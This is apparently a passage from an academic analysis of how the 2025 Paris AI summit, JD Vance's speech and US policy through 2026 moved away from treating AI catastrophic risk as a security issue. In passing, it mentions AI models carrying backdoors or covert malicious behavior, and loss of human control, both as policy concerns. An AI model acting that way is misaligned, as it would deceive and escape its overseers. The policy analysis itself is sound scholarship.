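Macron spent most of the speech pitching France to investors. He said the country had 35 sites ready for data centers and drew more than three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, with plenty left over to export. He contrasted the "drill, baby, drill" of his "good friend" across the ocean with his own "plug, baby, plug". He promised to keep defending copyright and protecting children, but he gave this audience no warning about misuse or loss of control, and he left regulation and the public interest for the next day. On February 11, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*, he drew three messages from the summit: faster innovation, trust and international governance. Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025) adds that he spoke of cyber threats and false information, and rejected "any subjugation" to the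 technology.

Ursula von der Leyen's speech is better evidence of a change, because she had repeated the extinction warning in 2023. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) still called the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety" and said that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. But she treated safety as groundwork that the earlier summits had already laid. She said that governments had together "built a shared consensus that AI will be safe" and that it was time to act.

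A consensus that AI will be safe is an assurance, and no finding or agreement had answered the fear of 2023. In Wæver's terms, Ursula von der Leyen had moved from insecurity to security, in which the problem remains but there is a response to it. She named the EU's AI Act as that response, describing it as one set of safety rules for 450 million people shortly before she promised to cut red tape. The Act gives the assurance some substance. Mark Scott, in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), noted that it requires risk assessments and audits before companies release advanced models, but that it would not be fully in force until late 2026.

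Von der Leyen's €200 billion was a target for money to be raised. Companies and investors in the European AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, and she added €50 billion through a new program, InvestAI. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) says the total included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training models.

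The talk of investment raises the possibility of replacement, in which a new threat takes the place of one that is leaving security politics. Macron said that France was "back in the race", and von der Leyen said that the race was far from over. A month later Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, told deputies that AI was central to sovereignty and security, and that France must not fall behind or depend too heavily on foreign systems (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). Here the referent object would be French or European independence, and the threat would be American and Chinese dominance.

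Macron also proposed building data centers faster through what he called the Notre-Dame approach, after the rapid rebuilding of the Paris cathedral. The government would set a deadline, streamline procedures and put one person in charge. "Let's rush," he told the investors. The press kit mentions a bill that would speed up permits and grid connections for data centers by classing them as projects of major national interest.

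Replacement fits these speeches only weakly. The urgency had moved to building AI faster, and the leaders offered shortcuts for that but none for controlling AI. This hurry has a trace of emergency politics, but nobody in the French or European leadership said that losing the race would threaten survival, or claimed exceptional powers. The faster permits were to go through parliament as an ordinary bill, and most of the money was private.

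### What the final statement contains

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* has six numbered paragraphs. In the English text posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the word "risks" occurs once, where the signatories promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They turn several other dangers into goals or subjects for study. They want to reduce digital divides, avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable, and learn more about its effects on jobs. Their topics for "global reflection" include safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property.

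Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement does not mention catastrophic harm, frontier AI, misuse in cyberattacks or biotechnology, or systems that people might fail to control. It also does not mention the AI Safety Institutes or the thresholds for severe risk that governments had begun work on in Seoul. The signatories at Bletchley considered it "especially urgent" to understand the dangers of the most capable models, while those in Paris stressed the "need and urgency" to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build up their own AI.

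One paragraph of the summit statement discusses the earlier summits. In it, the signatories say that benefiting from AI depends on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend Bletchley and Seoul for their part in international cooperation on safety, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Governments use "note" to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The words "safe, secure and trustworthy" appear twice in the statement, in lists of desirable qualities.

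The statement commits its signatories to little. Nine founding members, including France, Germany, India, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and Morocco, launched a platform for public-interest AI to support shared data, open tools and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and recognized a need to learn more about AI's effects on employment through a network of observatories. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the United Nations. None of these measures restricts what a developer may build or release. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) labels the statement an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, so the loss was in what governments were willing to say.

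The same Council notice shows that all EU member states had approved the text by the evening of February 6, four days before the summit opened. The next day, the Council of the European Union circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with only a small change to the title. Catastrophic risk was therefore probably removed from the statement during drafting, well before Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

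The United States may have pressed the drafters to leave out existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that it had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final version omits existential risk but includes the other two, and the United States did not sign it.

Taken alone, the statement looks most like stabilization. The governments stopped using the language of catastrophe, but nobody withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration or said its warning was mistaken. The disagreement over how dangerous advanced AI might become remained unresolved, and a government that wanted to return to it could cite the Bletchley Declaration, which other governments had just commended. Stabilization applies only in the looser sense, because the dispute was about a hazard and not between enemies.

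### Who signed and who refused

Sixty parties signed the summit statement: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Canadian copy and the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), both give this list. Other counts circulate because the French presidency first issued a longer list. That version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and includes 15 organizations, among them UNESCO, Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counted 61. The count of 61 may include late signatures, which the Élysée had told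 reporters were possible.

China signed the summit statement, as it had at Bletchley but not in Seoul. Britain and the United States did not. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the country would only sign what was in its "national interest" (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, Reuters). The British government explained more fully that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it" (quoted in *Paris AI Summit summary*, slides by the computer scientist Alistair Knott).

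Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide but unconfirmed speculation that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. Laetitia Saint-Paul, the French politician who chaired the March hearing with Chappaz, suggested that the United States wanted to keep its lead whatever the consequences and that the United Kingdom wanted room to catch up.

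Britain's explanation matters for the classification because Britain complained that the text contained too little about security. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, had not accepted that AI belonged entirely to normal politics. But it asked for more attention to national security, and its objection did not mention humanity, the referent object of the extinction statement, or the danger of losing control. Chappaz told the deputies that Britain had also taken an active part in the preparatory work, and France still hoped to win it over.

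### Where the safety material went

The scientific report on the risks of advanced AI that governments had commissioned at Bletchley was ready in time for Paris. Yoshua Bengio led the work with 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The British technology department, DSIT (2025), announced on January 29 that the findings would inform "crucial discussions" at the summit.

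Accounts differ on how the summit treated the International AI Safety Report. The UK government says the report "was presented" in Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it was discussed in a back room, and Campos and Touzet wrote that the summit sidelined the scientists behind it. Knott (2025), in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, told students that its authors had meant it to inform the discussions and that "that didn't happen". These accounts are compatible, since a report can be presented at a summit without being used in the main discussions. The final statement does not mention the report, which supports the critics.

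Campos, Touzet and Ó hÉigeartaigh all wanted the Bletchley process to continue, so they had reason to notice any sign that the summit was sidelining it. AI for Good, a United Nations platform that promotes uses of AI, was more sympathetic to the summit but described it in much the same way. Its *AI Action Summit report* called the safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". It also repeated a joke by a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, who summed up the safety report with the internet abbreviation for "too long, didn't read".

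The company frameworks fared worse. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish them in time for Paris, and the press kit said the summit would review such promises. Campos and Touzet report that the program included no follow-up from the companies. A company that had missed the deadline did not have to explain itself to the governments that had accepted its promise. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organizations hastily arranged their own presentations of the frameworks, and of emerging security threats, in hotels around Paris.

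Other safety work took place outside the main summit. Knott lists side events including the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a session on security with European leaders. Campos and Touzet saw real progress in research on risk management at such meetings, and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that Chinese experts were in Paris calling for cooperation on AI risk. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by co-chairs Singh and Verdier, a governance working group of 29 states, seven technology companies and other bodies surveyed the field in the months before the summit and included safety frameworks.

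Whether this amounts to silencing depends on the danger in question. Misuse of AI in cyberattacks stayed on the official program, at least in the crisis exercise, and Britain raised security when it refused to sign the statement. Loss of control is a better example of silencing. It had been treated as a security issue, at least modestly, since Bletchley, but in Paris it disappeared from the statement and the description of the trust track while the organizers were contrasting serious discussion with science fiction. Because the review of company promises was canceled, people who feared loss of control also had nobody to question.

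The comparison with Sierra Leone has limits. The women MacKenzie studied had no forum in which they could claim help as former fighters. Those who spoke about loss of control in Paris included some of the world's best-known computer scientists, and they had a government-funded report and newspapers that would print their complaints. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes the serving British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The summit silenced them locally by denying them an official hearing, but they kept their public voice and some allies in government.

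The people at risk are also harder to identify than in Hansen's example. If the danger is to humanity, nearly everyone is at risk, and hardly anyone chose the scientists and company heads who spoke on humanity's behalf. The organizers could reasonably reply that they had invited many people who were left out of the Bletchley summit.

### A wider agenda

The organizers defended the summit mainly by pointing to how many countries and people it included. According to the press kit, only seven countries took part in all the major international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. More than 700 people had joined the five working groups, and more than 500 organizations had attended meetings for civil society. Chappaz told the deputies that France had invited countries from all over the world, not only those that develop well-known models, because a technology with such large effects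 could not be left to a few big companies. Twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley.

The summit also addressed a wider range of dangers. The signatories say it was the first in the series to discuss AI and energy, and the press kit warns of growing inequality between those who control AI and those who only use it. The summit took up much of what civil society groups had found missing from the Bletchley agenda. In Copenhagen School terms, it politicized these issues by bringing them into a forum where governments could debate them and offer funding.

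Chappaz's main example was Current AI, a public-private foundation for open and public-interest projects that started with €400 million. That is a substantial sum for shared data and tools, but less than half a percent of the private investment Macron announced the same week. Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaints were not only about existential risk; he also found discussion of present-day harms "notably muted."

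Rearticulation, in Hansen's sense, requires a political solution to the threat that made the issue a security matter. The summit's agenda resembles rearticulation because it treated who owns and benefits from AI as the central political problem and offered institutions to address it, but it left the original threat unresolved. Similarly, if Denmark and Germany had set up a joint fishing program without settling their border, the program would have been useful, but the old grievance would have remained.

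The table sets the dangers of the Bletchley Declaration beside the main ones in the Paris agenda.

| Danger | Place in the Paris statement | What the summit provided |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyberattacks | None | A half-day crisis exercise |
| Misuse in biotechnology | None | A general promise in the press kit to address serious malicious use |
| Loss of human control | None | A presentation of the scientific report, outside the main program |
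| False information | Named as a risk | A promise of further work |
| Energy use | A priority | An observatory and a coalition for sustainable AI |
| Effects on jobs | A priority | A network of observatories |
| Concentrated markets | A priority | The public-interest platform and Current AI |

Almost all the remedies are in the lower half. For energy, jobs and market power, the summit took first steps that might lead to a political answer, though observatories mainly measure a problem. For the three dangers that had led governments to speak of catastrophe, it produced no remedy, no agreement on thresholds and no new evidence that the fear had been exaggerated. Von der Leyen's assurance came closest, but it rested on a European law that did not bind developers outside the EU market and was not yet fully in force.

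A defender of the summit could argue that the two halves of the table are connected. If catastrophe is most likely when a few companies race one another in secret, then open models, shared tools and a larger circle of governments might reduce the danger at its source. That would be rearticulation in roughly Gorbachev's sense, where a particular fear fades because the wider relationship has changed. The argument has some force for concentrated power but less for misuse, because anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. The organizers did not offer their agenda as a solution to loss of control, which would have required them to take that danger seriously.

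## What did Vance's speech do to AI risk?

The Paris statement dropped the warning of catastrophe without explanation. US Vice President JD Vance raised AI safety in order to set it aside. His speech on February 11 came too late to cause the omission, but in it he argued for leaving the subject alone and warned of different dangers. The argument that these dangers replaced catastrophe as a security threat depends on whether Vance presented any of them as a threat to survival.

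### Four points in fifteen minutes

The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) runs to 2,364 words, or about fifteen minutes. Vance announced four main points near the start:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
2. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
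3. AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs in the United States.

Vance spent the most time on regulation. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and to the GDPR, its data protection law. He said the cost of complying with the GDPR had led some small firms to block European users. He also complained that allies were pushing reliable power off their grids just as AI companies needed it. In return for partnership, he asked for international rules that help AI develop rather than strangle it.

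An Associated Press analysis in The Journal described the opening as a swipe at Joe Biden's administration and at a speech Kamala Harris had given at the earlier summit. Vance names neither of them in the transcript. He said that "our response" at such conferences was often too risk averse, which criticizes everyone who attends them.

### Setting safety aside

Vance used the word "safety" five times. He said he was in Paris "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. The future of AI, he said, would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He used the word twice more when he warned that large companies ask for safety regulation to protect their own position. Near the end, he conceded that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

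Vance gave the title of the Bletchley summit but never explained what its delegates feared. He did not mention extinction, biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

*Reconstructing desecuritisation* warns that a threat cannot be declared over, but this applies only partly to Vance's speech because he did not declare the AI threat over. He argued that safety could remain a concern as long as it was not the main one, and on that view the danger might be as large as ever. He cited no evidence that it had shrunk and, unlike Ursula von der Leyen, did not assure anyone that AI would be safe.

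His closing story fits the warning better. Vance had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He called such weapons "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones, and presented AI as another thing that people might consider dangerous. By comparing AI with a weapon, he kept it within the language of security that he had seemed to be leaving. But a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up, so the comparison limits the danger to who holds it and leaves out the fear that an AI system might act against its owner's wishes.

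Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes a long division between "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations of securitization theory, and examines how far a speech act can change its own context. Much of the context had already changed before Vance spoke. Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how the AI industry's leaders talk, points out that the Seoul summit had put innovation on the agenda in May 2024. The study treats the opening of Vance's speech as a symbol of a shift from safety to action, which seems fair. Although the shift began before his speech, Vance was the first person to state it so bluntly on behalf of the country with the leading AI companies.

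### The dangers Vance did name

The dangers in the speech differ a good deal in how close they come to securitization.

Vance discussed regulation in the language of survival, with an industry as the referent object. He said that restrictions would paralyze a promising technology, that bad international rules would strangle it, and that his administration would not "snuff out" startups. But his remedies were an action plan, friendlier policies and a request that other governments do the same, all of which belong to normal politics. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies, but not what it would do if they went ahead, which is how governments talk in trade disputes. He also warned that a new industrial revolution might never happen, but that would mean losing a possible gain rather than something that already exists.

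Vance went further in his Lafayette story, saying that if countries chose to hold themselves back on AI, they would alter not just GDP or the stock market but "the very future" of what Lafayette and the founders of the United States had begun. This is the closest he came to presenting caution as an existential threat, with the American political project as the referent object. One could argue that deregulation is then the exceptional measure, since an appeal to survival would be used to remove rules meant to protect the public. The argument would be stronger if he had asked governments to suspend laws or bypass parliaments, but he asked them to write different laws, and made the appeal in a single sentence at the end of an anecdote.

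Vance came closer to a full securitizing move when he discussed authoritarian use of AI. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had weaponized AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and that some regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance. He warned that countries that bought technology from such regimes were "chaining" themselves to a master who would seize their information infrastructure. He said the administration would block these efforts, "full stop", and keep adversaries from obtaining capabilities "that threaten all of our people". In the scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use, this is threat-based language because it includes an enemy, a direct harm and a population to defend.

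Even so, Vance did not ask for emergency powers. He promised to protect AI and chips from theft and to work with allies to extend those protections, both of which continue existing policy. He also called the behavior "hardly new". The passage takes up about a minute and a half of the speech.

Vance treated ideological bias in AI as an ordinary complaint. His examples were image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He called the episode ridiculous and said that people laugh about it now, and it is hard to securitize an issue while inviting the audience to laugh at it. His promise that American systems would never restrict free speech rested on a serious principle, but he did not suggest that the country's survival depended on it.

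Vance's point about incumbents is a familiar argument about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. He asked political leaders to consider whether a safety rule would benefit "our people" or the company requesting it. This is the most open to debate of his remarks on safety, because people can check who gains from a particular rule.

Vance also brought up job losses, mainly to deny that AI would cause them. He said AI would "never replace human beings" and promised American workers a seat at the table in major policy decisions. He played down fears of losing control of AI too, but made no comparable offer to the scientists who held them.

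The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement wanted to protect humanity from AI. Together, these passages of Vance's speech instead present American AI as needing protection from regulators at home and abroad and from foreign thieves.

### How people received the speech

American supporters of light regulation welcomed the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised a "full-throated rejection" of European precaution in favor of permissionless innovation, which means letting developers release products without prior approval. At the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Richards (2025) approved of the move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, thought that Vance was addressing the European Union, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist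 Party. Of these, only the European Union and Big Tech had much reason to reply. The delegates in the hall were the audience whose acceptance he needed, because he was asking their governments to relax their rules and avoid Chinese technology.

The press presented the speech as an attack on Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) contrasted the hands-off United States with Europe, which was tightening its rules, and China, which was expanding through state-backed companies. In a commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the speech a "broadside" against countries with burdensome regulation.

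European leaders agreed with Vance more than the word "rebuke" suggests. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), he endorsed Emmanuel Macron's emphasis on opportunity and told the delegates he was glad to find a "deregulatory flavor" in their conversations. Von der Leyen had also promised to cut red tape, though she defended the EU's AI Act and Macron still wanted international governance. They disagreed with Vance about whether European regulation builds trust or holds companies back. Their disagreement had little to do with whether advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

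Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who both work on AI risk, responded to the summit as a whole and not only to Vance. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) cites a *Financial Times* report in which Russell, a computer scientist, said that there could be no innovation without safety. Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, complained that the summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

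Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, was more hopeful. In *Emergency blog post*, written at a Paris airport, he noted that Vance had at least said that safety could not be thrown out entirely. He thought this acknowledged the problem more strongly, in some respects, than the leaked summit statement did. Because the speech played down every risk except the most extreme ones, Brundage also found it plausible that Vance would accept light rules aimed at those. This reading is generous, since Vance did not mention the extreme risks, and his silence fits indifference just as well.

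On capture, Brundage agreed that governments should be wary of industry but pointed out that Big Tech was not alone in warning of serious risks. He wrote that company heads and their staff had little to gain from raising the alarm under the new administration, and some still did. He also thought the scientific report prepared for the summit was well protected from industry influence. Vance's suspicion is therefore a good reason to examine who wrote a particular rule, but it does not show whether the danger is real.

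The speech kept safety in public debate, and probably did more to keep it there than the statement, whose signatories had given critics little to quote. But the debate it provoked was mostly about whether to regulate. "Hand-wringing" also describes the people who worry and leaves out what they worry about. That phrase and Vance's remark about incumbents gave other politicians two ways to dismiss a warning without examining it. They could say the speaker was anxious or had a commercial motive.

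### Replacement, silencing or a policy dispute

Some commentators thought the speech replaced the old threat with a new one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes its passage on hostile adversaries as a "security-centered narrative" that treats AI as critical infrastructure in a geopolitical struggle, and finds that major AI companies soon used the same framing in their advice to the US government. A commentary in SayIt, a Taiwanese online archive, went further and called the speech a "grave warning about AI's weaponization".

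This is hard to call replacement in Hansen's sense because the fear of foreign adversaries with AI was already present before the fear of catastrophe faded. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had written about China in such terms in 2019, and Biden's rules for cloud providers rested on a similar fear. Vance kept this older security concern and dropped a newer one that had existed alongside it. The speech also fits the term poorly because it spent only a minute and a half on adversaries, and none of its four points was mainly about them. VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial from the US government's broadcaster, opened with the industrial revolution and the harm of overregulation.

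Brundage's comments suggest a narrower shift, from safety to the security of AI itself. He was pleased that Vance wanted to protect AI technologies as well as chips from theft, and he called security "the new safety", a neglected problem that both American parties might agree to fund. But a company that prevents all theft of its model can still lose control of it. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) also worried that defining safety narrowly as security could leave out ethical problems such as biased decisions.

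Vance kept one danger and dropped another, much as officials did with the men and women who had fought in Sierra Leone. The comparison suggests silencing, which partly describes how he treated loss of control. He did not name that danger, his sword story did not allow for it, and he belittled the people who raised it. But they could still answer him in the press within days. He had no power to stop them and could only make American officials less likely to listen.

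MacCarthy wanted the silencing to go further. He hoped Paris would marginalize existential risk "once and for all", because he considered it a distraction from dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons design by non-experts. He thought the United States and Britain missed the chance to do this when they refused to sign the statement. He argued that policymakers had adopted "AI safety" as an elastic term for both the fears they took seriously and the ones that embarrassed them. If he is right, Vance's dismissal of AI safety was too broad even for someone who shares MacCarthy's doubts about extinction, because it made no exception for the dangers MacCarthy thinks governments should test for.

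Most of the speech can be explained without securitization theory. A new administration disliked European regulation, wanted to sell American technology and suspected large companies of asking for rules that suited them. This reading is compatible with desecuritization, which in the textbook sense ends in ordinary political debate of this kind. Vance treated regulation as negotiable and described the drawbacks of safety rules at length, but he did not estimate what harm they might prevent.

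The plain policy reading therefore explains most of what Vance said, and silencing explains how he treated loss of control. Replacement is the weakest of the three readings on the text alone, although the passage on adversaries and the Lafayette story gave his administration material for such a replacement. Vance claimed no exceptional powers in Paris, but the replacement reading would become convincing if the government later claimed them in the name of winning the race.

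## How did United States policy treat AI risk from January 2025 to spring 2026?

When JD Vance spoke in Paris, the Trump administration had been in office for three weeks and had already revoked the main American measure on advanced AI. Over the next year it renamed the federal institute that tested frontier models, published a national AI plan and tried to stop states from regulating AI. These actions are better evidence of US policy than a speech because they changed legal duties and agencies' priorities. The administration continued to treat AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons as national security problems, but loss of human control over AI nearly disappeared from federal policy.

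### The January 2025 orders

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it fifty-ninth of 78 orders and memoranda, between one on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism". He gave no reason that concerned AI and did not say whether frontier models were dangerous.

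The revocation ended the instruction to make developers report on their models, but not the national emergency behind Biden's rules for cloud providers. Trump reported the revocation in a March 17 letter to the Speaker of the House and added that the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity "remains in effect". A later president would not have to declare a new emergency to issue AI rules under that one.

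Trump signed a second order on January 23. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies had to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that policy. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed.

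The word "risk" does not appear in this second order, and "safe" appears only where the order cites the title of the one Trump had revoked. Agencies had to ask whether a measure obstructed American dominance, but not whether it reduced a danger. They had some room to keep security measures, because Trump listed national security among the purposes of dominance, along with human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

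Trump also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not mention China or any other rival. At this point his administration had dropped AI risk as a concern but had not named another danger of similar weight.

Neither of Trump's January orders referred catastrophic risk to a legislature or to a regulator's public proceedings. Trump instead gave three of his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for AI dominance. One could still defend the orders as a return to normal politics, since Trump used an executive order to remove a duty that Biden had imposed with one.

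### From safety institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

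This complaint is strange because the institute had no regulatory powers. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since CAISI was to hold AI systems to national security standards that would not limit the systems' developers.

The word "safety" may have been the real difficulty. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a belief in some Republican circles that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched censorship on race and gender under Biden. Kraus concedes that the term "AI safety" sometimes covers misinformation and discrimination. A politician who rejects the term for that reason may also dismiss concern about biological weapons, though Lutnick did not.

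Like its predecessor, CAISI was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might endanger national security. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The old institute had worked on much the same risks. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

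That is a fair description of the work on misuse. Loss of control fits the new mandate less well because of the word "demonstrable". Testers can measure how much a present model helps someone attack a network, but fears about loss of control largely concern systems that nobody has built yet. The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so CAISI's managers were free to study deception by American models. But the department explicitly told CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" only in foreign models.

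The department also gave CAISI several jobs that have little to do with danger. It became industry's main point of contact in the federal government and would assess international competition in AI. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards. Kraus recalls that the United States had announced an international network of safety institutes in fall 2024. Less than a year later, the department ordered the American institute to resist such regulation, including any by other members' governments.

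### What the AI Action Plan kept

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, under the heading "Winning the Race." Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and national security adviser Marco Rubio signed it. *Trump's Plan for AI*, by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes it as a 23-page outline of how the administration meant to win.

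The White House kept some of the earlier concern with catastrophe, mostly in the plan's final part, on diplomacy and security, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. There the advisers warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because American companies led the field, they reasoned that adversaries would probably soon have any dangerous capabilities found in American models. They wanted CAISI to test frontier systems with the developers, and federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for the work.

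The AI Action Plan's section on frontier models suggests that officials had not simply stopped caring about catastrophe. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock 2025), a commentary from legal researchers who study AI, lists that section first among the plan's promising recommendations. Bullock added that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed.

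The plan's strictest safeguard concerned biology. The plan recommended that every institution receiving federal research money use only suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA that screen orders and verify their customers, and that the government enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The duty would fall on laboratories and their suppliers, while AI developers would still cooperate with CAISI by choice. Even so, it was a concrete safeguard against one way an AI model might help someone kill many people, and the Paris summit had produced nothing comparable.

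The plan still addressed loss of control, but as a problem for technical research. It acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research program on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and on methods for controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead the program, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

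Scientists who fear losing control of AI want much the same research, but the White House wanted it because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. That reason justifies funding research to understand AI systems better and deploying them once they seem reliable enough. The plan sets no limit like the one in the Seoul commitments, beyond which a developer would not build the model at all.

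The advisers made a small allowance for dangers they had not listed. In the introduction they said the government must watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which would take "constant vigilance". They also recommended ordinary contingency planning, in which official playbooks for cyber incidents would cover AI failures so that a breakdown would do less harm to critical services.

### What the plan raised in its place

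The plan opens with a statement by Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. His advisers compared the contest with the space race and wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set world standards and gain economic and military advantages. The January order had not treated rivalry as a matter of national security in this way.

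This rivalry began before the Trump administration. Biden had expanded export controls on advanced chips to slow Chinese AI, and Kraus notes that in fall 2024 a congressional commission proposed a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Trump's plan continued the controls and recommended closer tracking of where chips end up. But Biden had also treated some dangers as common to both countries. He and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. Kraus judges that such international efforts had lost priority or fizzled by 2025.

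The plan discussed foreign rules under the heading of Chinese influence. It objected that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct with unwelcome "cultural agendas", or surveillance standards that Chinese companies had tried to shape. This grouped European safety rules with Chinese surveillance standards, though they have little in common except that the administration disliked both.

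On ideological bias, the White House wanted the government to buy large language models only from developers who kept them objective. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for companies. It also told CAISI to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. These instructions concerned purchasing, a guidance document and published research, and the White House did not treat biased AI as a threat to the country's survival in any of them.

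The more striking change was that the White House called Biden's AI rules dangerous. Biden had written them because he thought some AI models might be dangerous. In the introduction, Trump's advisers quoted Vance's warning that onerous rules would paralyze the technology, and said this was why Trump had rescinded "the Biden Administration's dangerous actions".

Some of the legal tools changed purpose too. Biden had based his reporting duty on the Defense Production Act. The plan lists the act as one of several possible sources of money for manufacturing technology, in a passage about drones and robots. The plan also recommends agreements that would give the military priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency, when the country would need more AI. Biden's cloud rules dealt with an emergency in which foreign hackers might misuse it.

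### The fight over state laws

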